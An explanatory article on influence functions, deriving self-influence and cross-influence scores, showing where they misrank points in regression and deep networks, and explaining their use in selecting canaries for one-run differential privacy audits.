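# Selecting training points by self-influence and cross-influence, and where influence functions fail for deep networks

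## What self-influence and cross-influence measure

Self-influence and cross-influence are scores that describe how a machine learning model depends on individual training examples. The self-influence of an example estimates how much worse the model would do on that example if it had been missing from training. The cross-influence of one example on another estimates how much worse the model would do on the second if the first had been missing. Researchers use these scores to look for labelling errors, to study what neural networks memorize, and more recently to choose test points for privacy audits.

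To measure how much a model reveals about its training data, a privacy auditor has to pick a thousand or so images from perhaps 50,000. Training on each one must have a clear effect on the model, and these effects must not overlap. Most images are unsuitable. A typical photograph of a dog, one among thousands, has almost no effect because the model would label it correctly without training on it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) gives an example at the other extreme, a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model is unlikely to predict "chair" for that image unless it trained on it. But if the auditor picks two such photographs that look much alike, training on either one makes the model more likely to predict "chair" for both, and the auditor can't tell which was in the training data.

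To select training points, *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) uses self-influence as a proxy for how detectable a point is, and cross-influence as a proxy for how much two points interfere with each other.

### The leave-one-out effect and its two cases

A model's loss on an example measures how wrong its prediction is. For a classifier, the loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so it is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and 4.6 if it is 1%. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the average loss over the training set.

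Write D for the training set, θ(D) for the parameters that training on D produces, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on an example z. The leave-one-out effect of a training point z′ on a point z is the change in the loss on z when someone removes z′ and trains again:

Δ(z, z′) = ℓ(z; θ(D without z′)) − ℓ(z; θ(D))

Self-influence and cross-influence are estimates of this quantity, for one point and for two:

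self-influence: I(z, z) ≈ Δ(z, z)

cross-influence: I(z, z′) ≈ Δ(z, z′), where z′ is not z

The first point in the brackets is the one whose loss changes, and the second is the one removed from the training set. A positive value means removing z′ raises the loss on z, so z′ was helping, and a negative value means removing z′ lowers the loss on z. If z′ is an exact copy of z, removing either one leaves the same data, so the cross-influence equals the self-influence.

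Authors differ on these conventions, which makes papers easy to misread. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, use the same sign but write the training point first. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, measure the effect of adding weight to z′ instead of removing z′, so their score is negative where Δ is positive. Like Dagréou and colleagues, they also omit a factor of 1/n, where n is the number of training points. This scales all scores equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, replace the loss with a performance measure such as accuracy and reverse the subtraction, taking performance with the point minus performance without it. The memorization score, covered in a later section, is a version of self-influence defined in this way.

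Anyone with enough computing power could measure Δ directly instead of estimating it. For n training points this takes n + 1 trainings, one on the full set and one for each deletion, so a set of 50,000 images needs 50,001. Neural networks need even more, because training normally starts from random parameters and visits the examples in random order. Two runs on identical data therefore end with different losses on the same point, and this difference can hide the effect of a single deletion. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, measuring one point's effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes at least on the order of 1/σ² trainings, so halving the error takes four times as many.

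An influence function avoids the retraining. It estimates Δ from a single trained model, using two quantities from calculus, the gradient and the Hessian.

### A model with one parameter

Self-influence and cross-influence are easiest to see in a model that predicts the same number θ for every input. Suppose the training set is the four numbers 0, 1, 2 and 9, and the loss on a number y is ½(θ − y)². The average loss is then a parabola in θ with its minimum at the mean of the data, θ = 3.

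The gradient of a loss is its slope, the rate at which it rises as the parameter grows. For the number y the slope is θ − y, so at θ = 3 the four slopes are 3, 2, 1 and −6. They add up to zero because the 9 pulls θ up as strongly as the three smaller numbers pull it down, so the total loss is lowest there. Without the 9, the remaining slopes add up to 6, and θ must decrease until they add up to zero again. How far it moves depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Each of the three remaining losses has a curvature of 1, which gives a total of 3, so θ moves down by 6/3 = 2 to 1, the mean of 0, 1 and 2.

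Doing this for every point gives all the leave-one-out effects exactly, with no estimate involved:

| Change in the loss on | after removing 0 | after removing 1 | after removing 2 | after removing 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.5 | +2.2 | +1.1 | −4 |
| 1 | +2.5 | +1.6 | +0.7 | −2 |
| 2 | +1.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 9 | −5.5 | −3.8 | −1.9 | +14 |

The diagonal shows each number's effect on its own loss. All four values are positive, and the outlier's is by far the largest. Off the diagonal, removing 0, 1 or 2 raises the loss on the other two and lowers the loss on 9, while removing 9 lowers the loss on 0 and 1. The table is not symmetric: removing 9 lowers the loss on 0 by 4, but removing 0 lowers the loss on 9 by 5.5. The zero in the last column is a coincidence, because removing 9 moves θ from 3 to 1, and both are the same distance from 2.

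These values depend on the whole training set, not just the point. If the set has ten copies each of 0, 1 and 2 and a single 9, the mean is about 1.26, and removing the 9 lowers it only to 1. The effect of the 9 on its own loss drops from 14 to about 2, because the combined curvature of the other thirty points' losses limits how far θ moves.

In a network with millions of parameters, the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and the curvature is a square table of numbers called the Hessian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope in parameter i changes as parameter j changes. The table determines how the loss bends along any direction in parameter space. A Hessian is positive definite if the loss bends upwards in every direction, as it does in the bowl.

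A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. If the line stays strictly above the graph between those points, the loss is strictly convex and has at most one minimum, so retraining can end in only one place. Deep networks have non-convex losses, whose surfaces can have many valleys, with saddle-shaped passes between them that bend up in some directions and down in others. If the one-parameter curve had two dips instead of one, removing a training point might slightly shift the dip where θ sits, much as in the bowl. It might also send the retrained θ into the other dip, and we can't reliably predict that from the curvature around the old θ.

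### Canaries and the one-run audit

Membership inference means guessing from a model's output whether a given example was in its training data. The simplest method, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses as its starting point, is to guess "yes" whenever the loss on the example is low, because training lowers the loss on the examples it uses. The self-influence Δ(z, z) is the loss on z without z in the training data minus the loss with it, which is the difference that membership inference has to detect.

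A canary is a point that an auditor places in the training data to test whether its presence is detectable. Common canaries are mislabeled images and blank images. They are meant to show something closer to the worst-case leakage. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that testing only on ordinary training data may systematically underestimate the true leakage.

Many audits check differential privacy, a formal guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A proof gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound, since nobody could reliably guess whether someone's data was in the training set if ε were small.

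Audits of this kind used to be very expensive. One training run with one canary gives one guess, right or wrong, and a single guess may be right by luck. Kamath (2024), in *NeurIPS 2023 Outstanding Paper*, recalls a group that trained 250,000 small models to audit one algorithm. They did find a bug in its privacy proof, though by their own account 1,000 models would have been enough. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many runs with many canaries in a single run:

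1. The auditor fixes a set of m canaries and flips a fair coin for each.
2. The algorithm under audit trains one model, on the ordinary data plus the canaries whose coin came up heads.
3. The auditor computes a score for every canary from the result. Dagréou and colleagues use minus the loss, so that a high score suggests that the canary was in.
4. The auditor sorts the scores, guesses "in" for some number of the highest and "out" for some number of the lowest, and abstains on the rest.
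5. The auditor compares the guesses with the coin flips and turns the number of correct ones into a lower bound on ε.

The last step works because, ignoring δ, differential privacy limits each guess's probability of being right to e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1. Steinke and colleagues prove that a high number of correct guesses in one run is no more likely than if each guess were an independent coin flip with that probability of being right, so a binomial bound applies. If 90 out of 100 guesses are right, the bound rules out any ε below about 1.25 with 95% confidence.

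They tried the method on an image classifier trained with a proven guarantee of ε ≤ 4 and obtained ε ≥ 1.8 in the white-box setting, where the auditor sees the model's parameters at every step of training. In the stricter version of the black-box setting that *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) studies, auditors can only insert examples and look at the finished model, and their bounds tend to be weaker. Some looseness comes from the method itself. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that even for the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normally distributed noise to a number, the one-run bound falls short of the true ε however carefully the auditor tunes it.

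Auditors also report a measure of detection that does not involve ε, the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate. They set a score threshold that at most 5% of the left-out canaries exceed, then compute the share of included canaries that exceed it. With 1,000 canaries, about 500 are included and 500 left out, so at most 25 left-out canaries exceed the threshold. Blind guessing would also catch about 25 of the included canaries, a rate of 0.05. In the experiments of Dagréou and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, canaries drawn at random from the data give a rate of 0.05, no better than blind guessing. When they select canaries by influence and then optimize them further, the rate is 0.31, or about 155 out of 500.

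Accuracy alone would hide much of this. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attackers. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is a threat to anyone. Similarly, the low-loss rule reached 60% accuracy on a CIFAR-10 model, but it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its "yes" should be most reliable. Easy images have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them, so an auditor who relies on the loss needs canaries with high self-influence.

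Carlini and colleagues recommend a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, far stricter than 5%. A one-run audit with 1,000 canaries can hardly use a rate that low, because 0.1% of the 500 left-out canaries is less than one canary.

### From regression to neural networks

The idea of scoring data points by what would change without them is much older than the privacy problem and comes from statisticians who worried about outliers. In the example above, changing the 9 to 900 raises the mean from 3 to almost 226, while the median stays at 1.5. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, gave this sensitivity a general form, the influence curve, which is essentially the derivative of an estimate with respect to a small change in the data.

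Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, introduced the measure now known as Cook's distance, which deletes one data point, refits the regression and records how far the coefficients move. He also showed that for least squares, an exact formula gives the result from the full fit alone, without any refitting. One of his examples relates US employment from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The regression fits 1956 worst, and 1962 has the most unusual inputs, but removing 1951 moves the coefficients most. To have much influence, a point needs both a somewhat poor fit and somewhat unusual inputs.

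Researchers later tried to use the influence curve as a theoretical foundation for deletion diagnostics, but Cook (1986) thought it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for this purpose.

Koh and Liang brought the method into machine learning in 2017. Like Cook, they asked what a model would predict if a given training point had been absent, and they started from a formula in a 1982 book by Cook and Sanford Weisberg. They thought the method had gone unused because it required computationally demanding second derivatives and assumed a smooth, convex loss. They reduced the computation by finding a way to get the scores without writing out the Hessian. The assumption was harder to remove. Their derivation takes the Hessian to be positive definite, and they note that it may not be for a network trained in the usual way.

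## The influence formula, derived and checked on linear regression

The influence formula comes from removing a training point gradually. The weight on the point's loss in the training objective decreases from its full value to zero, and the best parameters shift along with it. An exact formula gives the rate at which they start to move, and the influence estimate assumes that this rate stays constant until the weight reaches zero.

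### Deriving the formula

Write L(θ) for the total training loss, the sum of ℓ(zᵢ; θ) over all n training points. Any penalty on large parameters counts as part of it. Let t be the fraction of the point z′ that is gone, and let θ(t) be the parameters that minimize

L(θ) − t ℓ(z′; θ)

At t = 0 this is the ordinary training loss, so θ(0) is the trained model θ(D). At t = 1 it no longer includes the loss on z′, so θ(1) is the model retrained without z′.

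The gradient is zero at a minimum. With ∇ for the gradient, this gives, for every t,

∇L(θ(t)) − t ∇ℓ(z′; θ(t)) = 0

This step assumes that training reached a true minimum. If training stopped early, the gradient at θ(0) is not zero, and further training would move the parameters even if no training point were removed.

Differentiating the condition with respect to t gives an equation for the speed dθ/dt. With ∇² for the Hessian, it reads

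[∇²L(θ(t)) − t ∇²ℓ(z′; θ(t))] dθ/dt − ∇ℓ(z′; θ(t)) = 0

At t = 0 the second term in the brackets vanishes. Writing H for the Hessian of the total loss at the trained parameters, and leaving out θ where it means those parameters, what remains is

H dθ/dt = ∇ℓ(z′), and so dθ/dt = H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

The Hessian H maps a small step in the parameters to the change in gradient it causes, and H⁻¹ maps a change in gradient back to the step that causes it. Removing z′ leaves the other points with a total gradient of −∇ℓ(z′), so the step H⁻¹∇ℓ(z′) should bring the gradient back to zero.

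This requires H to be invertible. If the loss is flat in some direction, many different steps cause the same change in gradient and no inverse exists. In practice people then add a small constant to the diagonal of H, which is called damping. The derivation also needs a smooth path θ(t) to differentiate. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) obtains this path from the implicit function theorem, which guarantees a unique differentiable path near t = 0 if the loss is twice continuously differentiable and strongly convex. Strongly convex means that the loss bends upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction.

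The next step goes from the initial speed to the full removal:

θ(1) ≈ θ(0) + H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

This is only accurate if the removal is a small perturbation. Koh and Liang use the average loss, in which each point has a weight of 1/n, so a larger n makes removing one point a smaller change. The size of the change also depends on which point is removed, as the regression example below shows.

Finally, the chain rule converts the shift in the parameters into a change in the loss on any point z. The loss on z has slope ∇ℓ(z), so multiplying this slope by the shift, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives

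I(z, z′) = ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

This treats the loss on z as linear over the whole step, which again requires the step to be small. Because H is the Hessian of the summed loss, the score already includes the factor of 1/n that some papers omit, so it equals the predicted change in loss. None of the assumptions holds exactly for a deep network.

The two gradients alone already give a kind of similarity between z and z′. The factor H⁻¹ adds what Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points. Removing z′ moves the parameters far in directions that hardly affect the loss on the other points, and only slightly in directions that affect the loss on many of them. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier, logistic regression, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and scored the training images by their effect on a test image of a 7. Without H⁻¹, every 7 in the training set was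 scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. With H⁻¹, many of the 7s were scored as harmful.

### The influence matrix

Applying the formula to every pair of training points fills an n × n table, the influence matrix, with self-influence on the diagonal and cross-influence everywhere else. In the one-parameter example with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 9, the slopes at θ = 3 are 3, 2, 1 and −6, and the four curvatures of 1 add up to H = 4. Each entry is the product of two slopes divided by 4:

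| Estimated change in the loss on | after removing 0 | after removing 1 | after removing 2 | after removing 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.25 | +1.5 | +0.75 | −4.5 |
| 1 | +1.5 | +1 | +0.5 | −3 |
| 2 | +0.75 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −1.5 |
| 9 | −4.5 | −3 | −1.5 | +9 |

Unlike the table of exact effects, this one is symmetric, because H is. It gives −4.5 for the effects of the 0 and the 9 on each other, where the exact values are −5.5 and −4, and −1.5 for the effect of the 9 on the 2, which is actually zero. On the diagonal, all four self-influences are 64% of their exact values (9 instead of 14 for the 9, for example), so they are too low but ranked correctly.

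If H is positive definite then its inverse is too, so gᵀH⁻¹g is positive for any nonzero gradient g and the diagonal has no negative entries. The exact effect of a point z on its own loss can't be negative either, provided the original and retrained models both reach the lowest possible training loss. This holds even without convexity. Switching from the original parameters to the retrained ones can't lower the total loss with z included, because the original ones minimize it, and can't raise the total without z, because the retrained ones minimize that. The two totals differ only by the loss on z, so the switch can't lower that loss. A negative self-influence therefore indicates that H is not positive definite or that the computation of H⁻¹ is inaccurate, not that the point is unusual.

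Because H is positive definite, we can represent each point z by the vector a(z) = H^(−1/2) ∇ℓ(z), and I(z, z′) is the dot product of a(z) and a(z′). Self-influence is the squared length of a point's vector. Cross-influence is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so its absolute value is at most √(I(z, z) · I(z′, z′)). The numbers 0 and 9 have self-influences of 2.25 and 9, so their cross-influence is at most 4.5 in absolute value. It reaches that limit because the model has only one parameter, so all the vectors lie on the same line.

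Two training points have zero cross-influence only if their arrows are perpendicular, and in p dimensions at most p nonzero arrows can all be perpendicular to one another. An auditor who wants a thousand canaries with positive self-influence and no cross-influence therefore needs a model with at least a thousand parameters, and neural networks have far more.

### Exact effects in least squares

Linear regression is a good place to test the formula because the exact answer is available without retraining. The model predicts xᵀθ for an input x, and the loss on a point with label y is ½(y − xᵀθ)². Write e = y − xᵀθ for the residual at the fitted model, the part of the label that the fit misses. The gradient of the loss is −e x, and H is the sum of xxᵀ over all training points. The self-influence is then

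I(z, z) = e² xᵀH⁻¹x = e² h

where h = xᵀH⁻¹x is the leverage of the point. Leverage depends only on the inputs. If the label of a point goes up by 1 and someone refits the model, the prediction at that point goes up by h. At h = 0.01 the other data almost entirely determine the prediction, and at h = 0.99 the point almost entirely determines its own.

To get the exact effect, take the point's own term out of the Hessian, which leaves H − xxᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind:

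(H − xxᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + H⁻¹xxᵀH⁻¹ / (1 − h)

The remaining points have a total gradient of e x at the old parameters, and since their loss is exactly quadratic, a single step of −(H − xxᵀ)⁻¹ e x lands on the new minimum. That step simplifies to −e H⁻¹x / (1 − h). It raises the residual at the removed point from e to e/(1 − h), so the exact change in its loss is

Δ(z, z) = (e²/2) · (1/(1 − h)² − 1)

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) derive both expressions in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*. Their figures are twice as large because their loss is e² instead of e²/2.

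The influence function gives a step of −e H⁻¹x, which points in the right direction but is too short by a factor of 1/(1 − h) because H still includes the removed point's curvature. The estimate also ignores the upward curvature of the loss along the step. Both errors make self-influence too small. In the one-parameter example, every number has a leverage of ¼. For the data point 9, correcting the step length raises the estimate from 9 to 12, and adding the curvature of the loss gives the exact value, 14. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) builds a correction from the factor 1/(1 − h).

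If all points had the same leverage, the underestimate would be harmless, since the ranking would survive. In real data leverage varies, and then the ranking can go wrong. Consider a regression with eight training points in three groups, where each group has a parameter of its own:

- In group A the model predicts a constant, and the two labels are 0 and 2. The fitted constant is 1.
- In group B the model also predicts a constant, and the four labels are 0, 0, 0 and 2. The fitted constant is 0.5.
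- In group C the model predicts a slope times the input. The label is 0 at input 1 and 2 at input 10. The fitted slope is about 0.198, so the prediction at input 10 is 1.98.

Each group has one point with the label 2, and a model trained without that point would predict 0 for it. We call these points A, B and C.

| Point | Residual e | Leverage h | Residual without the point | Estimate e²h | Exact effect |
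|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5625 | 0.875 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.0004 | 2.0 |

The estimate ranks the points B, A, C, but the correct order is C, A, B. Point C is the worst case. Its loss is 0.0002 when it is in the training set and 2 when it isn't, so the model fits it almost perfectly only because it trained on it. An auditor wants a canary to behave this way, but C's estimated influence is less than a thousandth of that of either other point.

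Suppose the model fitted without the point has a fixed residual r on it, and only the leverage h varies. The model fitted with the point then has residual (1 − h)r, so the estimate equals r²h(1 − h)² and the exact effect equals r²h(1 − h/2). The exact effect keeps rising with h, but the estimate rises only until h = ⅓ and then falls towards zero. Past h = ⅓, the more completely the model memorizes a label, the lower the label's score, because the loss on a memorized label has almost no gradient. As Dorseuil and colleagues show, the ratio of the estimate to the exact effect approaches 2(1 − h)² as h approaches 1. An input orthogonal to all the others has a leverage of exactly 1, so the model fits whatever label the point has, and the point's self-influence is zero.

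### How often this matters

If H is invertible, the leverages of all the training points add up to the number of parameters p, so the average leverage is p/n. With 10 parameters and 10,000 points, the average is 0.001, and at this leverage the estimate is only about 0.15% too low. The influence function is therefore very accurate for most points in a classical regression. It is less accurate for outliers, which are what people usually use it to find.

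*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that influence functions can rank the wrong training point first even in linear models, where they are commonly thought to be accurate. In the paper's construction, all labels except two follow a linear rule exactly, and the goal is to find the point whose removal most changes the prediction at a test input. Whenever the two exceptional points differ in leverage, there are label errors for which the influence function picks the wrong one. The paper adds that estimates for the extreme points can be badly off even when the overall correlation between estimates and true effects is high.

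Large errors also become more common as the number of parameters approaches the number of data points, since the average leverage then approaches 1. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on logistic regression, which is convex, using features from pretrained networks. On film reviews with 512 features each, the influence function predicted the effect of removing small sets of reviews well when reviews far outnumbered features, but became less accurate as they reduced the number of reviews. On 1,800 images of dogs and fish with 2,048 features each, it was accurate only under strong regularization. In an experiment similar to inserting a mislabelled canary, they gave a test image the wrong label, for instance "truck" for a car, added it to the training set, and estimated how removing it would change the model's output for that image. The influence function tended to underestimate the change.

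Regularization helps because a penalty on large parameters adds curvature that remains when a data point is removed. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) bounds the shortfall for a linear quantity, such as a prediction score, when one or more copies of a single point are removed. The effect computed with a full Newton step, which uses the curvature of the remaining data, lies between the influence estimate and 1 + σ/λ times that estimate, where λ is the strength of the penalty and σ is a bound on the curvature that comes from the data. With a weak penalty, the upper limit is too high to be informative.

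Classification follows the same pattern. For a logistic regression that gives probability q to a point's correct label, Dorseuil and colleagues' self-influence formula gives h(1 − q)/q, where h is a version of leverage that gives more weight to points the model is unsure about. As q approaches 1, the score goes to zero, whether the model is confident because the image is easy or because it has memorized the label.

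The label's distance from the true relationship, rather than from the fitted model, would separate these two cases. Dorseuil and colleagues make this precise for linear regression with normally distributed inputs and noise. They hold one point fixed, draw the rest of the data at random, and compute the expected effect of removing the point. For the loss used here, it is roughly ε²m/(n − p), where ε is the point's error under the true relationship and m measures how unusual its input is in the population. Fitting the model can't shrink ε the way it shrinks the residual e. But ε is unknown in practice, and we can compute only e from a single fitted model.

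### When two points do not affect each other

An auditor also needs to know whether one canary changes the loss on another. In least squares, the cross-influence of two training points with inputs x and x′ and residuals e and e′ is e e′ xᵀH⁻¹x′. The factor xᵀH⁻¹x′ is the cross-leverage, which measures how much the prediction at one point changes with the label of the other.

Dagréou and colleagues give the exact effect for two canaries, with no first-order approximation. They start from a model fitted to the ordinary training data alone and write K for the Gram matrix, the sum of xxᵀ over those data. K has the same form as H but leaves out the canaries. Let r₁ and r₂ be the residuals of the two canaries under this model, and define

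c = x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₂ and s = x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₁

Adding canary 1 to the training set moves the prediction at canary 2 by r₁c/(1 + s), and so changes the loss on canary 2 by

½ (r₁c/(1 + s))² − r₁r₂c/(1 + s)

Both terms contain c, so the effect vanishes when x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₂ = 0. Dagréou and colleagues call two such canaries K⁻¹-orthogonal. The loss on canary 2 can also stay the same if the model already predicts canary 1 perfectly, so that r₁ = 0, or if the prediction at canary 2 overshoots the label and ends up equally far away on the other side, as it did with the 2 in the one-parameter example. Both of these cases depend on the labels, whereas c = 0 keeps the prediction at canary 2 fixed whatever label either canary has.

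This differs from the inputs being perpendicular in the ordinary sense. Suppose the training data have the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), all with label 0, so the model starts by predicting 0 everywhere. Canary 1 has the input (1, 0) and the label 1. Adding it changes the two parameters from (0, 0) to (0.4, −0.2). The first parameter rises to fit the canary, and the second falls to keep the prediction at (1, 1) close to 0. A second canary at (0, 1) is perpendicular to the first, yet its prediction drops from 0 to −0.2. At (1, 2), which is not perpendicular to (1, 0), the two changes cancel and the prediction stays at 0. The independent pair is therefore (1, 0) and (1, 2), because independence depends on K⁻¹, and the training point at (1, 1) makes the best value of each parameter depend on the other.

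Orthogonality is a useful test for an audit because checking pairs is enough. A one-run audit trains on a random combination of its canaries, and 1,000 canaries have 2^1000 possible combinations. In principle a third canary could create a dependence between two others. But adding canary k to the data changes x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₂ by

−(x₁ᵀK⁻¹xₖ)(xₖᵀK⁻¹x₂) / (1 + xₖᵀK⁻¹xₖ)

which is zero if all pairs are orthogonal. So if the 499,500 pairs pass the test on the ordinary data, then in least squares no canary affects the prediction at any other in any of the 2^1000 combinations.

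Leave-one-out effects don't give this guarantee, because they describe only what happens when a single point leaves the full dataset. If the regression above includes a second copy of point C, removing either copy raises the loss on the other by only 0.00015, and the estimated cross-influence is about 0.00005. These values are small even though the loss on each copy is 2 when both are missing. A low loss therefore shows only that at least one copy was in the training data. Hu and colleagues prove that removing c copies of a point with leverage h together changes a prediction by c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times as much as removing one, or about 200 times as much here. The cross-influence, though tiny, is as large as the self-influence of either copy, which is a sign of duplication. The orthogonality test detects the problem directly, since x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₂ is 100 for the two copies.

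Dagréou and colleagues apply the result to neural networks through the last layer, which is a linear model on the features that the earlier layers compute. These features replace x, and K becomes their Gram matrix. The exact result assumes squared loss and fixed features. A classifier usually trains on a different loss, and its features change as it learns, so for a network orthogonality is only a proxy for independence.

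## Computing the scores in a neural network

The influence formula contains H⁻¹, but the Hessian H of a realistically sized neural network is too large to store or invert. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 25 million parameters, so its Hessian has 25 million rows and columns. At four bytes per entry, it would fill 2.5 million gigabytes, and inverting it would take around 10²² operations. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia et al., 2021) computed the exact Hessian of a network with 3,000 parameters but could not do so even for one with 800,000.

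Computing the scores requires only one vector per point, x = H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), rather than the whole inverse. The self-influence of z, ∇ℓ(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z), is then ∇ℓ(z)ᵀx. The vector x, called the inverse-Hessian-vector product, has one entry per parameter and solves the equation Hx = ∇ℓ(z). Several methods can solve this equation, at least approximately, using only products of H with a vector.

Such a product Hv takes little compute because it is just the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. We could estimate this rate by computing the gradient at θ and at θ + 0.001v, subtracting the first from the second, and dividing by 0.001. Automatic differentiation, the part of machine learning software that computes gradients, finds it exactly without forming H. It takes the dot product of the gradient with v, which is a single number, and differentiates that number. According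 to *How to compute Hessian-vector products?* (Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues, 2024), computing one of these products takes about as much compute as a gradient, though practitioners often think it takes too much to be practical.

### Conjugate gradient and LiSSA

The regression in the previous section with inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has a Hessian H with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). For the gradient g = (1, 0), the exact solution of Hx = g is (0.667, −0.333).

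The conjugate gradient method starts from zero and moves along g by the best distance, which brings it to (0.5, 0). It then computes the residual, g − Hx = (0, −0.5), and combines this with the previous direction so that the second move doesn't undo the first. The second move reaches the exact solution. With p parameters, the method needs at most p moves, apart from rounding errors, and it usually gets close much sooner. Each move takes one Hessian-vector product, which is normally computed over the entire training set because H must stay the same from move to move. H must also be positive definite.

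LiSSA, the solver that Koh and Liang used for large problems, works with random batches of training data instead. It adds up the series

H⁻¹g = g + (I − H)g + (I − H)²g + …

where I is the identity matrix. Along a direction with curvature c this is the geometric series 1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + …, which adds up to 1/c as long as c is between 0 and 2. If some curvatures are larger, the user first scales H down. With the 2 × 2 Hessian above scaled by ⅓, ten terms give (0.658, −0.325).

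The series converges slowly in directions of low curvature. If the largest curvature is 1 and the smallest is 0.001, each term reduces the remaining error along the flattest direction by only a thousandth, and getting within 1% takes about 4,600 terms. Every term needs another Hessian-vector product, and the whole series must be recomputed for each training point. For the network with 800,000 parameters, Schioppa and colleagues needed 4,900 seconds to compute self-influence on a tenth of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with only ten LiSSA steps per image.

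### Negative curvature and damping

Both solvers break down in directions where the curvature c is negative. At c = −0.1, for example, each term of the LiSSA series is 10% larger than the one before. Deep networks have such directions, along with many in which the loss is almost flat, so in practice people change the matrix before inverting it.

The usual substitute for the Hessian is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but drops the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. For a one-parameter model that always predicts θ², with loss ½(y − θ²)², the second derivative is 6θ² − 2y and the Gauss-Newton version is 4θ². At θ = 0.5 and y = 1, they are −0.5 and 1, respectively. The two are equal when the model fits the label exactly, and the Gauss-Newton version is never negative. The same holds for the common classification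 losses.

The curvature can still be zero, so it also needs damping. Damping adds a constant to the diagonal, which raises the curvature by the same amount in every direction. Software usually adds this constant to the Hessian of the average loss, so the scores lack the factor of 1/n.

Unlike that factor, the damping constant can change the ranking. Suppose point A has a gradient of 0.1 along a direction of curvature 0.001, and point B has a gradient of 1 along a direction of curvature 1. Self-influence is the squared gradient divided by the damped curvature:

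| Damping | Self-influence of A | Self-influence of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

Without damping, A scores ten times as high as B, but with a damping of 0.1, A scores only about a ninth as high as B. The ranking reverses at a damping of roughly 0.009. With very large damping, the ranking depends only on the length of the gradient and no longer on the curvature.

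It isn't obvious which order to believe. A's undamped score depends on a curvature that is very hard to measure. Overestimating it by 0.001 would halve the score, and underestimating it by 0.001 would make the score infinite. The same error changes B's score by 0.1%. Schioppa and colleagues prove more generally that noise in the Hessian causes variance in the solution that grows as 1/c². But an unusual example can move the model furthest in low-curvature directions, and an auditor is looking for unusual examples.

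Stopping a solver early has a similar effect to damping. After ten terms of the LiSSA series, A scores 0.10 and B scores 1, almost the same as with a damping of 0.1. Damping also makes the series converge faster, in about 50 terms instead of the 4,600 above. Two people who compute influence functions on the same network may therefore get different rankings because of settings that neither thought important. For selecting canaries, Dagréou and colleagues list the number of canaries, the number of candidates and the batch size, but no value for damping. Damping also changes what the score measures, a problem that belongs to the discussion of non-convex networks.

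### Arnoldi projection

Schioppa and colleagues approximate the directions of strongest curvature once and reuse them for every point, instead of solving a new equation for each. They start from a random vector v and multiply repeatedly by H, each time removing the part that lies along the earlier vectors. Multiplying by H stretches a vector most along the directions of strongest curvature, so after 200 products, combinations of these vectors approximate those directions well. The method keeps the strongest 10 to 100 directions and their curvatures. A point's score is the sum of its gradient's squared components along these directions, each divided by the corresponding curvature.

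The slow step runs once per model. It took 353 seconds for the network with 800,000 parameters and about 15 hours for an image model with 300 million. Scoring is fast after that, because the software can compute the few components it needs without holding a full gradient in memory. On a noisy collection of 100 million German-English sentence pairs, Schioppa and colleagues computed self-influence for 2.2 million pairs an hour.

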